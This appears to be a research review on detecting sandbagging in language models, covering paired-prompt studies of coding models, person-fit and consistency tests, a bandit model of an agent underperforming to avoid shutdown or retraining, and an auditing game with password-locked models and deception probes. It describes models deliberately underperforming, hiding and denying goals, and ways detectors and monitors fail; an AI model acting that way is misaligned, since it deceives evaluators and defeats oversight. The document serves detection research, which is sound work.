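gersonkroiz also tried other methods. One replaced the five-point scale with yes-or-no questions about specific flaws, and it found no difference either. Another used 282 prompts from CyberSecEval 4, a test set that Meta and CrowdStrike built. There, static analysis graded the code, meaning that a program scanned it for known flaws without running it, so the customer's name couldn't influence the grade. If each prompt ran once per condition and the baseline was near 19%, this test had about a 64% chance of detecting CrowdStrike's effect, or more with a paired analysis. Its null result deserves more weight than the first one.

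Another set of programming problems tested whether the triggers made DeepSeek-R1 worse at coding in general. The model solved them normally, even when the prompt described the employer as a company promoting Falun Gong. It began to refuse only when the prompt linked the company to a "Falun Gong terrorist group".

Together, these attempts make a large effect on all kinds of code unlikely. They don't rule out a rise of a few points, or an effect confined to tasks like CrowdStrike's. Repeating CrowdStrike's own tasks with a few triggers chosen in advance and many more runs could settle the matter. Detecting a difference between 22.8% and 27.2% with 80% power would take about 1,500 answers per condition if the samples were independent, and fewer with pairing.

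### Newer tests of coding models

In May 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen ran a similar test on newer models. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), says three of four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the prompt said the code was for the US government. The vulnerability score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder rose by 130%, and the other two whose scores rose went up by 20% or less. Kimi K2.5's score stayed the same, and the score of the one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, fell by 18%. Booz Allen said it had no proof that the flaws were intentional.

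Booz Allen's design improved on CrowdStrike's in some ways. The technical appendix to *What's in America's Code?* lists four neutral customers, including a football fan club and a local restaurant, which could show how much scores vary when the customer shouldn't matter. Booz Allen also wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they involved China or Russia. One pair asked for a tool to detect a state-linked hacking group, either China's Volt Typhoon or Russia's Cozy Bear. A model that refuses only the Volt Typhoon prompt is reacting to China, while one that refuses both may be reacting to security work for the United States.

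Booz Allen says the Chinese models refused the Chinese version and accepted the Russian one in every case. That is hard to reconcile with its own chart, which shows no model refusing 100% of tasks related to China. Still, a consistent difference between otherwise identical requests would be strong evidence of a trigger, and anyone can recognize a refusal without a grader.

The evidence about code quality is weaker. Each of the five models was supposed to attempt eight tasks under 27 conditions, which makes 1,080 combinations in English alone. Refusals reduced the 3,389 test runs to 1,016 scored answers, less than one per combination on average. Booz Allen repeated some tests up to 15 times, so other combinations must have had no scored answers. Booz Allen gives no p-values or confidence intervals, and a reader can't tell how many answers the 130% is based on.

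Some of the prompts also broke the rule of changing only one thing. For one set of experiments, Booz Allen used longer descriptions of the user. The neutral one said only that the model was a senior software engineer, while the American one added a defence contractor, classified systems, two security standards and an instruction to write hardened code. A difference in results between these two could come from the nationality, the length or the security instructions. The Chinese description was much closer to the American one, so those two make a better pair.

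On October 21, 2026, a third company, Hirundo, which sells modified AI models, published a narrower test of Qwen3-Coder. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing's Adversaries* (Luria, 2026) reports that Hirundo asked thousands of times for the same web service, which had to let users sign up, log in and store a secret, and changed only the customer. Hirundo then attacked each working app with ready-made exploits, so the customer's name couldn't bias the grading.

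The model built 190 apps for a US defence contractor and 190 for a Chinese one. The two prompts were otherwise nearly identical. Antipov (2026), in *Скрытый коммунизм в строках кода или обычная криворукость?*, reports that 70% of the apps for the US contractor and 59% of those for the Chinese one were hackable (p ≈ 0.025), which matches Hirundo's headline figure of a 19% relative increase. McNemar's test doesn't apply, because there is only one task and no app for one contractor is matched to a particular app for the other.

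Hirundo's other headline results use different measures or comparisons. Apps for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28% more likely to let users read each other's secrets. When the prompt also asked for secure code, apps for the US contractor were 27% more likely to be hackable than apps for neutral customers, but this comparison used only 70 apps per prompt. Even without the security instruction, comparing each pair of the four customer types on two kinds of flaw gives 12 possible comparisons. Correcting for all 12 lowers the significance threshold to about 0.004, and the difference between the American and Chinese contractors wouldn't meet it. That comparison wouldn't need the correction if Hirundo had chosen it in advance.

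CrowdStrike collected 250 answers per condition across 50 tasks, while Hirundo collected 190 on a single task. Hirundo's result is fairly precise for this web service, but it can't show whether the model treats customers differently when it writes a payment system. Hirundo also has a commercial interest in the result, since it offers a modified Qwen3-Coder that it says no longer has the problem. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) found no independent replication by November 1 and no response from the Qwen team.

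### Users who seem malicious

Paired prompts can also test whether models quietly give less help to people they have reason to dislike. In 2026, researchers took 494 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of medical conversations, and wrote two versions of each. Both asked the same medical question, but one implied that the user was doing something wrong. In one pair, a woman is sorting receipts when she notices that her husband has suddenly begun to slur his words. The receipts are pledges for a charity drive in one version and fakes that cover up her theft of donations in the other.

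Most of HealthBench's criteria are objective, and each adds or subtracts points. For example, an answer may gain points for recommending a suitable drug or lose them for recommending a useless remedy. The researchers ran the experiment four times and averaged the results. The models tended to score lower on the malicious versions because their answers were shorter and covered less. In a simplified example, a model asked about antidepressants discusses six drugs with a student facing an exam and four with someone planning to rob a bank.

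The advice that remained was no worse. To check this, the researchers had a language model pick out the statements on which the two answers contradicted each other, then judge each statement without seeing the rest of the answer. Statements from the malicious versions were not consistently more or less accurate.

The p-values were low even though the confidence intervals around the average scores were wide, because scores varied far more between medical questions than between two versions of the same question. The score differences between versions were small, and not every model showed them.

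The researchers excluded refusals and answers that focused on ethics at the expense of the medical question. If either version of a question produced such an answer, they dropped both versions for that model. Without this rule, open refusals would have lowered the average and looked like hidden underperformance. But the rule also means that each model's score covers only the questions where it addressed the medical question in both versions, so different models are scored on different sets of questions.

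A comment about the bank robbery might also take up space otherwise given to medical advice. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the analysis without any answer that mentioned ethics. The results changed little, although the p-values rose for the models that lost the most answers. Models that other developers had modified not to refuse showed a similar drop, which makes ordinary refusal a less likely explanation. A model might still partly refuse without saying so, which would be hard to tell from sandbagging.

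HealthBench also tends to favour long answers, and many of its criteria reward points that are relevant but not central. Part of the lower score may therefore reflect brevity that wouldn't harm a patient. The researchers found little sign of a drop in tasks where saying more doesn't raise the score:

- **Literature reviews.** Models cited fewer papers and made fewer claims for malicious users, though not very consistently. The share of invented papers didn't change in any consistent way.
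- **Multiple-choice questions on dangerous science.** The researchers asked repeatedly until the model complied. Two Llama models more often put their answers in the wrong format for users who claimed to be terrorists or criminals, but their correctly formatted answers were just as accurate. No other family of models showed this.
- **Machine-learning code.** Programs written for malicious and ordinary users trained models equally well, but the samples were small.

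Counting the Llama models' badly formatted answers as wrong would have made a difference in formatting look like a loss of knowledge, with a p-value of 6 × 10⁻¹³ for the smaller model.

The pairs can also mislead if their wording introduces a second difference. In an early version of the literature experiment, the malicious user was often writing something like a racist tweet, while the ordinary user was preparing a professional report. A tweet needs less detail than a report, so a model that gave each user what they needed would have seemed to be deliberately withholding detail from the malicious user. The researchers rewrote the prompts to remove this difference and searched for other confounders, but couldn't rule them out.

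### Education and command of English

A user who seems poorly educated or writes imperfect English may also get worse answers. In 2024, Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at MIT tested this on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 by adding short biographies of invented users to multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. The models tended to be less accurate when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English, though the drop varied by model and type of question. Refusals were part of the problem. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions from less educated users who weren't native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography.

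These models are now old, and similar studies have also found inconsistent results across models and settings. The way a study signals the user's background probably explains some of the inconsistency. Adding a biography doesn't change the question, but rewriting the question in broken English may make it harder to understand, in which case a wrong answer could be a misreading unrelated to who is asking. To separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the user's background, a tester could ask the model the original and rewritten questions with the same biography, and then change only the biography.

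A less experienced reader may need a simpler explanation, so a grader that rewards detail would count good teaching as underperformance. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the right answer is the same for every reader.

Users have suggested other triggers that nobody seems to have tested properly. Some say, for example, that Claude does worse when they are rude or when the task is boring. Rudeness would be fairly easy to study with paired prompts, as long as the polite and rude prompts were equally long and gave the same information about the task. Boredom would be harder to study, because making a task more interesting usually changes the task.

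## Answer patterns that separate hidden ability from inability

Paired prompts only help a tester who suspects a particular trigger. If a model holds back on every question in a test, there is no contrast to measure, and its total score looks like a weak model's. Its individual mistakes may look different, though. A weak model tends to get easy questions right and hard ones wrong, and it guesses when it can't work out the answer. A sandbagging model has to choose which questions to miss and what to answer instead, and its choices may not resemble a weak model's errors. Several tests look for this difference using only the answers. Each relies on an assumption about how a sandbagging model fails, and will miss one that fails differently.

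### Scores worse than guessing

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did, with patients and suspects who might be faking an impairment. In a forced-choice test, the examinee has to pick one of a fixed set of answers. Someone with a real impairment will guess and score near chance, while someone who is faking may recognise the right answer and pick another, and so score below chance.

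*Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering* (Tsuji, 2023) describes a theft suspect who was pretending to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He chose the wrong set in all of more than ten trials. Someone who was guessing would get ten in a row wrong about once in a thousand attempts.

A longer test leaves room for a few right answers. On 50 two-choice questions, a guesser averages 25 correct, and the chance of 16 or fewer is

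P(X ≤ 16) = [C(50, 0) + C(50, 1) + … + C(50, 16)] / 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.008

A score of 16 therefore suggests that the examinee knew many of the answers and avoided them. The clinical review *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* treats a score significantly below chance as the essential sign of faking. It describes suspiciously low scores that are still far above chance as much harder to interpret.

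The calculation assumes that people who don't know the answer choose at random, which isn't always true. If the less valuable set always held more coins, someone who counted coins would be wrong every time without intending to deceive. Similarly, an honest but badly informed model could score below chance on a benchmark full of common misconceptions. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry* recommends the method for hearing tests but notes that technical or procedural errors can also produce below-chance scores. If the options were swapped in the answer key for a two-choice benchmark, a model that answered 90% of the questions correctly would score 10%.

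Checking for below-chance scores also misses many fakers. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that the check catches 40% to 60% of fakers in laboratory studies, while about 95% of genuine performers pass. Roughly 40% of people told to fake an impairment avoid the right answers. Another 45% to 50% suspect that doing so would expose them, so they mix right and wrong answers to score near chance.

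When people try to produce a random sequence of two options, they switch between them about 60% of the time instead of 50%. Orthey and colleagues asked students to fake red-green colour blindness over 100 trials and counted how often they switched between right and wrong answers. The count separated the students from simulated guessers with a score of 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This method probably wouldn't transfer well to language models, because testers often put each benchmark question in a fresh conversation, where the model can't see its earlier answers and so has no sequence to balance.

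The number of options matters too. With ten options, a guesser gets 10% right on average. On 50 such questions, a guesser has a 0.005 probability of scoring even as low as zero, and a 0.034 probability of scoring one or less. A tester needs hundreds of questions to get convincing evidence from a ten-option benchmark.

### What small models do when told to fail

In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tried the clinical method on three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini). Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects under four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 answers across the three models. One instruction told the model to "deliberately underperform" and act like a much weaker model. Before collecting data, Cacioli registered the prediction that accuracy would fall significantly below the 10% expected from guessing in at least three of the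 12 combinations of model and subject.

None did. The lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama on law. The results for Qwen and Phi provide little evidence about the method, because both models mostly ignored the instruction. They gave the same answer as under the ordinary prompt to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject.

Both models could avoid right answers when explicitly told to. Asked to choose the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored between 2.4% and 5.4% in three subjects, and Phi scored between 3.0% and 5.4%. In law, the effect was absent or too small to detect. Qwen scored 12.0%, and Phi scored 8.4%, which is well within the range expected from guessing on about 167 questions. So a model told to underperform doesn't necessarily find the right answer and avoid it, which is the behaviour that detection by below-chance scoring relies on.

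Llama followed the instruction to underperform, but in a way that the clinical method wasn't designed to catch. It chose option E for 31.8% of its answers and F for 26.1%, regardless of the question. When it was told to underperform, its accuracy on physics questions fell by 22.7 points if the right answer was A but rose by 32.7 points if it was E.

The clustering could have come from the benchmark, if its designers tended to put tempting wrong answers in the middle of the list. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, tested this by rotating the ten options, so that each answer's text moved to a new letter. The study measured clustering with normalised entropy:

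H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ / ln 10

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that use letter i. H is 1 if a model uses all ten letters equally and 0 if it always picks the same one. Llama's entropy was 0.972 under the ordinary prompt and 0.681 when told to underperform. It chose E for 51.2% of its answers before the rotation and 49.9% after it, even though every option's text had moved. The benchmark's layout therefore doesn't explain the preference.

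Llama was still reading the options, however, and some of its knowledge still affected its answers. It chose E on about half of all questions, but on 72.1% of those where E was correct. Likewise, it chose G on 12.8% of all questions, but on 34.0% of those where G was correct. If it had ignored the options completely, it would have chosen each letter about as often when that letter was correct as it did overall. The influence of its knowledge may be why the registered test of the idea was ambiguous. Llama kept the same letter after rotation on only 37.3% of questions, short of the 50% that Cacioli had required.

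Looking for shifts in answer position assumes that a sandbagging model takes a shortcut instead of working out a believable wrong answer for each question. It also requires a record of how the model spreads its answers when it is trying. A model that can't work out the answer may also favour one letter, and Phi chose J for 18.8% of its answers under the ordinary prompt. Nobody knows the false-alarm rate, since other unusual or high-pressure prompts might cause the same clustering. The evidence comes from a single compliant model released in 2024, and Cacioli thinks more capable models may not show this clustering.

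### Missing the easy questions

The questions a person misses may reveal that they are faking. Orthey and colleagues describe an earlier study by Frederick and Foster, which used a reasoning test with questions ranging from very easy to nearly impossible. Honest examinees did worse as the questions got harder, while fakers scored below chance on the easy questions and rose towards chance on the hard ones. In another case, a patient had to remember a five-digit number for five, ten or fifteen seconds. The length of the wait barely affected the difficulty, and a five-year-old scored above chance at all three lengths. The patient scored at chance after five seconds and below chance after the longer waits, apparently because he thought a longer wait should make the task harder.

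**Item response theory** gives a way to measure such oddities. Test designers developed it for human exams, where it estimates a person's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of results. In a common version, the probability that a test-taker passes a question is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, P is one half. The number a, called discrimination, sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. To calibrate a benchmark for AI models, researchers give it to many models and find the values of θ, a and b that best fit all the answers.

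Once the questions are calibrated, a **person-fit statistic** shows how well one model's answers match the pattern expected at its estimated ability. The best-known such statistic is

l_z = Σ w(x − P) / √(Σ w²P(1 − P)), with w = ln(P / (1 − P))

where x is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The weight w is positive for questions the model should pass and negative for those it should fail, so missing an easy question and passing a hard one both lower l_z.

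Suppose a test has five easy questions (b = −2.2) and five hard ones (b = 2.2), all with a = 1. A model that passes any five of the ten gets an estimated ability of 0, so it should pass each easy question with probability 0.90 and each hard one with probability 0.10. If it passes all the easy questions and none of the hard ones, l_z is 1.05. If it passes three easy ones and two hard ones, its score is still five out of ten, but l_z falls to −3.16.

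*Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) explains that l_z does not follow the standard normal distribution when the ability estimate comes from the same answers, as the statistician Snijders showed in 2001. A tester therefore can't rely on the standard normal threshold of −1.645 to give a 5% false-alarm rate. It is safer to calculate l_z for many honest models and set the threshold from their results.

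*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) did this with HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests on which refusing counts as correct. It set the threshold at −0.87, which flagged 10% of 171 ordinary models. A threshold of −1.28, the value a normal distribution gives for 10%, would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more sandbagging.

The study induced "sandbagging" by telling models that an evaluation was under way and instructing them to behave with maximum caution, which raised their safety scores. This resembles a model that behaves better when it knows someone is watching. A model that hides knowledge of chemistry would lower its score instead, and the study didn't test that. The statistic treats unexpected passes and unexpected failures the same way, so the method may also detect hidden knowledge, but that would need a separate trial.

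The instruction applied to every question, only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only to questions containing a trigger phrase. The researchers worded it plainly, as a persona, or with an incentive. The table shows how many runs the person-fit test flagged.

| Where the model was extra cautious | Plain | Persona | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 10 of 11 | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
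| After a trigger phrase | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Every question | 2 of 11 | 2 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

For the two selective kinds, the test caught 80% to 100% of runs under every wording. The samples were small, so a result of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. When the caution applied to every question, the test caught only 35% overall. Person-fit relies on a sandbagger changing its behaviour on only some questions, so that no single level of ability explains all its answers. If a model becomes more cautious on every question, its answers look like those of a generally cautious model.

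Comparing a model with its own past results catches many of the runs that the first test misses. The researchers re-estimated each model's ability, θ, from 40 questions and compared the result with the earlier estimate. Uniform caution raised θ by a median of 1.69, enough to turn a 50% chance of passing a typical question into 84%. This second test flagged 84% of the uniform runs, and the two tests together caught 94% to 97% of runs of each kind. Their combined false-alarm rate is at least the first test's 10%, and probably higher.

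The second test assumes the model once answered honestly. A new model has no earlier results, and one that has sandbagged since its first evaluation will have consistent but false results. An ordinary update can also change a model's measured ability without any sandbagging.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is high if sandbagging is rare. Suppose 50 models out of 1,000 sandbag selectively and the person-fit test catches 90% of them. It will flag 45 sandbaggers and 95 honest models, so about two thirds of its alarms will be false. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues present the threshold as a choice of how many honest models an auditor is willing to re-examine, which seems the right way to treat it.

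Server bugs and safety filters can also produce a low l_z when a model is hiding nothing. A bug that ruined answers at random would spoil easy questions along with hard ones, and so would a filter that reacted to particular words, like the one that diverted ordinary health questions from Fable 5. However, *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion* points out that l_z is most sensitive to random answering and less sensitive to choosing the same option repeatedly, which is close to what Llama did in Cacioli's experiments.

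All the models in the HarmBench experiment were prompted to sandbag. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues warn that models trained to sandbag might be harder to catch, because they could vary their answers more cleverly.

### Asking the same question in different ways

*Same Question, Different Lies*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, introduces Cross-Context Consistency (C³), a method that needs results only from the suspect model, whereas calibrating a benchmark takes results from many models. The tester asks each question in several wordings and measures how much the answers differ.

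The method assumes that a model that doesn't know something will make consistent errors, while one that is pretending has to decide each time how to look weak. In their summary for the International Conference on Machine Learning, the researchers compare this to two colleagues, one who is struggling and trips over the same things every time, and one who is avoiding extra work and has to keep choosing where to hold back. The second colleague's choices don't match when the same task returns in a different form. For example, a model that is wrong about a chemical's boiling point might give the same wrong figure for three wordings of the question, while a model hiding what it knows might give a low figure, then a high one, and then claim not to know.

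To compare answers automatically, the tester converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The cosine distance between two embeddings u and v is

d = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The distance between the two lists is 0 if they point in the same direction and grows as they diverge. The tester averages the distances, and a high average is a sign of sandbagging. The method needs no access to the model's internals and no examples of sandbagging to learn from. *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, a related workshop paper by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, reports that cross-context consistency caught 67% of sandbagging at a 5% false-alarm rate, and describes the problem as still open.

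Other researchers interpret inconsistency in nearly the opposite way, as a sign that the model probably doesn't know the answer. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) presents a method, also called C3, that likewise changes the context of a question and compares the answers. It treats stability as a sign that an answer is well supported. Across six benchmarks and 16 main models, more consistent answers tended to be more accurate.

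The two findings can both be true. Models may be steadier when they know an answer than when they don't, and least steady when they are pretending. But a tester can't tell from unstable wrong answers alone whether the cause is weak knowledge or sandbagging. Honest errors can be stable or unstable. The image-tracing models described earlier often repeated exactly the same wrong sequence, while the agents that judged financial data sometimes reversed their conclusions on identical data. Sampling adds more variation, so a tester should also repeat each wording several times and check that answers differ more between wordings than between repeats of the same wording.

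C³ needs a comparison with honest models that have the same accuracy on the same questions. If those models are just as inconsistent, the inconsistency is not evidence of sandbagging. Some sandbagging models would also be perfectly consistent. A model trained to give one particular wrong answer to each question could repeat it in every wording, and a model that always chose option E would do so regardless of wording.

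### A lie detector that recognised the model

The workshop paper's main result, from a different approach, shows how easily a lie detector can learn the wrong thing. Lin and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier, on the embeddings of honest and deceptive answers. It caught 89% of the sandbagging in a test that mixed answers from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive answers came from the same model.

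The probe had learned to tell models apart rather than to detect deception. If most of the deceptive examples come from one model and most of the honest ones from another, a classifier can do well by recognising the first model's phrasing. Lin and colleagues confirmed this by giving the probe honest answers from two different models, which it still separated accurately.

They found a similar problem in trusted monitoring, in which a model that developers trust reads another model's output and rates how suspicious it looks. The ratings depended heavily on correctness, with wrong answers tending to get higher suspicion ratings (a correlation of −0.66 between correctness and suspicion). A monitor like this would tend to accuse any model that makes many mistakes, so it is close to useless for telling sandbagging from inability, since both produce wrong answers.

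The researchers recommend three checks for future detectors: compare honest and sandbagging answers from the same model, control for whether the answers are correct, and see whether the detector also reports a difference between two honest models. Cacioli's position study passes the first check because it compares Llama with itself. For the person-fit test, it would help to know the alarm rate for the same models without the instruction to be cautious.

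### A model that budgets its score

Of these tests, only the count of switches between right and wrong answers in the colour-blindness study uses the order of the answers. Order might be revealing in some evaluations, because a model that deliberately stays under a limit has to keep track of how much ability it has already shown. In *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) worked out how a perfectly calculating agent would behave in that position and built a test from the result. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with uncertain payoffs. In the "survival" version, the game ends if a running total crosses a threshold.

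In their model, the agent faces 50 tasks that measure dangerous abilities. Each answer scores between 0 (totally safe) and 90 (extremely dangerous), and the agent wants high scores. If its total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down or retrain it. If it stays below the threshold, they release it, and it can then do as it likes for a further T′ steps. At any point in the test, the value of the agent's best plan is

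value = expected payoff from the rest of the test + P(survival) × T′ × μ

where μ is the average score of its most dangerous action, 78.4 in their simulations. If T′ is 100, release is worth 7,840 points to the agent, while one more dangerous answer is worth at most 90. It is then not worth taking even a 2% risk of being caught for the sake of one answer. In the simulations with a lenient threshold, the agent used its most dangerous action for roughly the first five to ten tasks and then switched mainly to safer ones. With a strict threshold, it held back much sooner.

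The tester calculates how probable the sequence of scores is if the agent is following this optimal plan, then divides that by how probable it is if the agent is incapable and takes the safest action every time. For example, a test might begin with two scores of 90 on tasks where the optimal plan calls for the most dangerous action. That action scores 90 with a probability of 0.75, while an incapable agent does so with a probability of 0.01. The two scores are therefore (0.75/0.01)² = 5,625 times as likely from a sandbagger as from an incapable agent.

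Dyer and colleagues reversed the usual arrangement by making sandbagging the null hypothesis, so a false positive in their test means clearing an agent that is sandbagging. This puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is harmless, which suits a safety evaluation but would be an odd way to judge a complaint against a provider.

Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 sequences for each explanation at each setting. With a threshold of 500 points, which leaves room for five of the most dangerous answers, the test separated the two explanations almost perfectly, however long the agent expected to be free afterwards. With a threshold of 100, which leaves room for only one, the test was almost useless once T′ reached 100. Under this stricter limit, the agent's best plan is to act incapable nearly from the start. They conclude that evaluators could make sandbagging easier to detect by keeping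 models from learning how strict a test is or how much freedom would follow.

The test assumes that a sandbagger calculates the best plan and sticks to it, and that the tester knows enough about the agent's goals and beliefs to calculate the same plan. Real incapable models also vary more than an agent that takes the safest action every time. The results come entirely from simulated agents, with no language model involved. Dyer and colleagues acknowledge that an advanced model might also anticipate the test and sandbag less predictably.

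A sandbagger could copy a weaker model's answers, including its pattern of passing easy questions and failing hard ones. If the imitation were perfect, both models' answers would have the same distribution, and no analysis of them could tell the models apart, however many questions the tester asked. Imperfect imitation can be enough in practice. In the auditing game that Taylor and colleagues ran, sandbagging models that imitated weaker ones defeated the detection methods that relied on answers alone.

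## Tests that alter the model or read its internals

A sandbagging model can copy a weaker model's answers, but it still has the ability it is hiding. An auditor with a copy of the weights can try to bring out that ability by training the model a little further, damaging it slightly or changing its internal activity while it answers. The auditor can also read that activity without changing the model, looking for signs that it is deliberately giving a wrong answer.

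### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, compared these methods in a game they published in December 2025. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two were password-locked, meaning they underperformed unless a particular string or format appeared in the prompt. As proof that the ability was still there, the password had to raise the model's score on at least one task by 10 points or more, and the gain had to be statistically significant. The other three models were benign, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to see whether harmless peculiarities would cause false alarms.

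A blue team of similar size received the weights and the test results without being told which models were sandbagging. The tasks included reasoning puzzles, programming, graduate-level science, hacking challenges and tic-tac-toe. The team could compare each model with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest. It had 160 person-hours in phase one to read answers, try different prompts and examine internal activity, then another 80 person-hours in phase two, when it could also train the models. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to every sandbagger and no more than 50% to every benign model.

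| Model | What it was | Blue team's estimate, phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign, switched languages while reasoning | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign, a small model padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team got one model right in phase one and two in phase two, while tossing a coin would have got two or three right on average. After phase one, it recommended deploying only Cedar. The team's estimates are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules rewarded high probabilities.

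Both sandbaggers imitated a weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in Cedar's answers. The team also tried many system prompts, including Bible verses, hoping that one would cause a jump in the score that revealed sandbagging. The prompts helped Cedar less than they helped Yew and the honest reference model.

Meanwhile, the benign models seemed to be underperforming on purpose. An AI agent that read Baobab's answers noticed a score of 49.9% and suggested that the model was aiming for 50% to avoid suspicion. Yew was the reference model with extra layers that did nothing, yet the blue team became suspicious when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. The team expected more from a model of Yew's apparent size, so it mistook ordinary weakness for pretence.

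The same text-based methods had worked fairly well in an easier trial game, where the benign models had no distracting habits. The blue team caught one of two sandbaggers, became moderately suspicious of the other, and accused no benign model.

### Probes that look for deception

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, the score is

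s = w · h + b

where h is the list of numbers that represents a token at some layer. Training sets w and b so that s is high for one kind of example and low for another. The blue team's probes never saw any sandbagging in training. The team told each model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character, followed this with a true or false statement, and trained the probe to tell the two situations apart. It hoped that deliberately wrong test answers would produce similar activity to the dishonest statements.

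Earlier work gave some reason to expect this. In *White box control at UK AISI*, Bloom and Taylor found that deception probes did consistently well on small models told to sandbag, while a language model reading those models' written reasoning did worse as the tasks got harder.

In the game, the probes gave Cedar high scores on many tasks. Later analysis showed that the scores fell when Cedar received its password, even after controlling for whether its answers were correct, so the scores didn't just reflect mistakes. This was the best evidence available in phase one, but the blue team didn't trust it enough to rely on it.

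The team had good reasons for caution. Baobab's double negatives set off the probes although it was hiding nothing. Maple looked deceptive because the team had compared it with too few ordinary conversations, and the effect disappeared when they used more. The probes also failed on Oak, scoring it no higher when it was sandbagging than when it was unlocked. This may be partly because Oak sandbagged only on hacking challenges, where a model can fail by entering a bad command without stating a falsehood. Taylor and colleagues later trained probes on examples of sandbagging, but these did about as well as the originals and also missed Oak.

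After the game, the researchers also tried sparse autoencoders, which break internal activity into thousands of recurring features, each with a rough description. One feature, about acknowledging possibly incorrect information, was more active in Cedar during tests than in ordinary chat. But in the unmodified Llama model that Cedar was built from, the most active feature during tests was about refusing unethical requests, even though the tests contained no explicit refusals. An auditor could easily have taken that as a sign of sandbagging.

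More varied training data has since improved probes considerably. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on about 153,000 conversations to recognise statements that the model believes are false. The tester adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" at the end of a conversation and compares the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No".

They tried this on eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. For five of them, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with scores between 0.904 and 0.997, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The version trained to sandbag on maths had the lowest score, 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal when someone simply asks. Once the conversation contained an example of the sandbagging, the score rose to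 0.93. If they are right, a probe for lies will miss a model that underperforms out of trained habit without believing that it is doing so.

On these eight models, the probes had no clear advantage over a simpler test that used each model's probabilities for admitting or denying a lie. The simpler test had a median score of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probes.

Another of the eight models promoted a fictional cloud company, but only to users whom the system prompt marked as enterprise customers. For those users, the probe flagged 94% of the model's false denials. It flagged only 2% of the same denials for users marked as free customers, because in that setting the model behaved like the original and may not have "believed" it had the goal. An auditor who never activates the trigger may therefore find no deception, even with full access to the weights.

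### Training on a correct answer

In fine-tuning for elicitation, the auditor picks a question the model got wrong, obtains a correct worked answer from a stronger model, and trains the suspect model on that one example many times. The auditor tests the model during training and keeps the best result. A model can't learn graduate-level physics from one worked answer, so a large improvement suggests that it already knew the subject.

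Training was the most effective method in the game. It restored both sandbaggers' full performance on every task where they had been holding back, and the blue team used it to catch Cedar in phase two. It would probably have caught Oak too, since later analysis found a 35-point gain on the hacking challenges, but the team ran out of time before training on that task.

But honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team still believed it was sandbagging. The honest reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100%, because the opponent always played the same way and a model could succeed by repeating the moves in the example. In other cases, the worked answer may have shown the model a better format or a more careful way to reason. Keeping the best of many test results also makes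 the gain look larger than it is.

Even when a model is sandbagging, the gain from training may not measure how much it was holding back. Oak's password raised its hacking score by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain from training was ordinary improvement. A gain from training shows that a model can do better with help, but it doesn't prove that the model was holding back.

The blue team hoped that removing sandbagging on one task would also remove it on others, while ordinary learning would improve only the trained task. When the team trained Cedar on a science question, its score rose by 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 on tic-tac-toe. But the honest reference model also gained 10 points on the reasoning puzzles after training on a programming question, as much as it did from training on the puzzles themselves. Oak barely improved on tasks it hadn't trained on, so this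 test would have missed it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests didn't help either, and most scores fell.

An evaluator who only wants to know how dangerous a model could be may not need to tell sandbagging from ordinary underperformance, because training removes both. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* makes this point but argues that detection still matters, since a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. It adds that outside evaluators don't always have permission to train a model, and that messy, open-ended tasks may have no perfect answer to train on.

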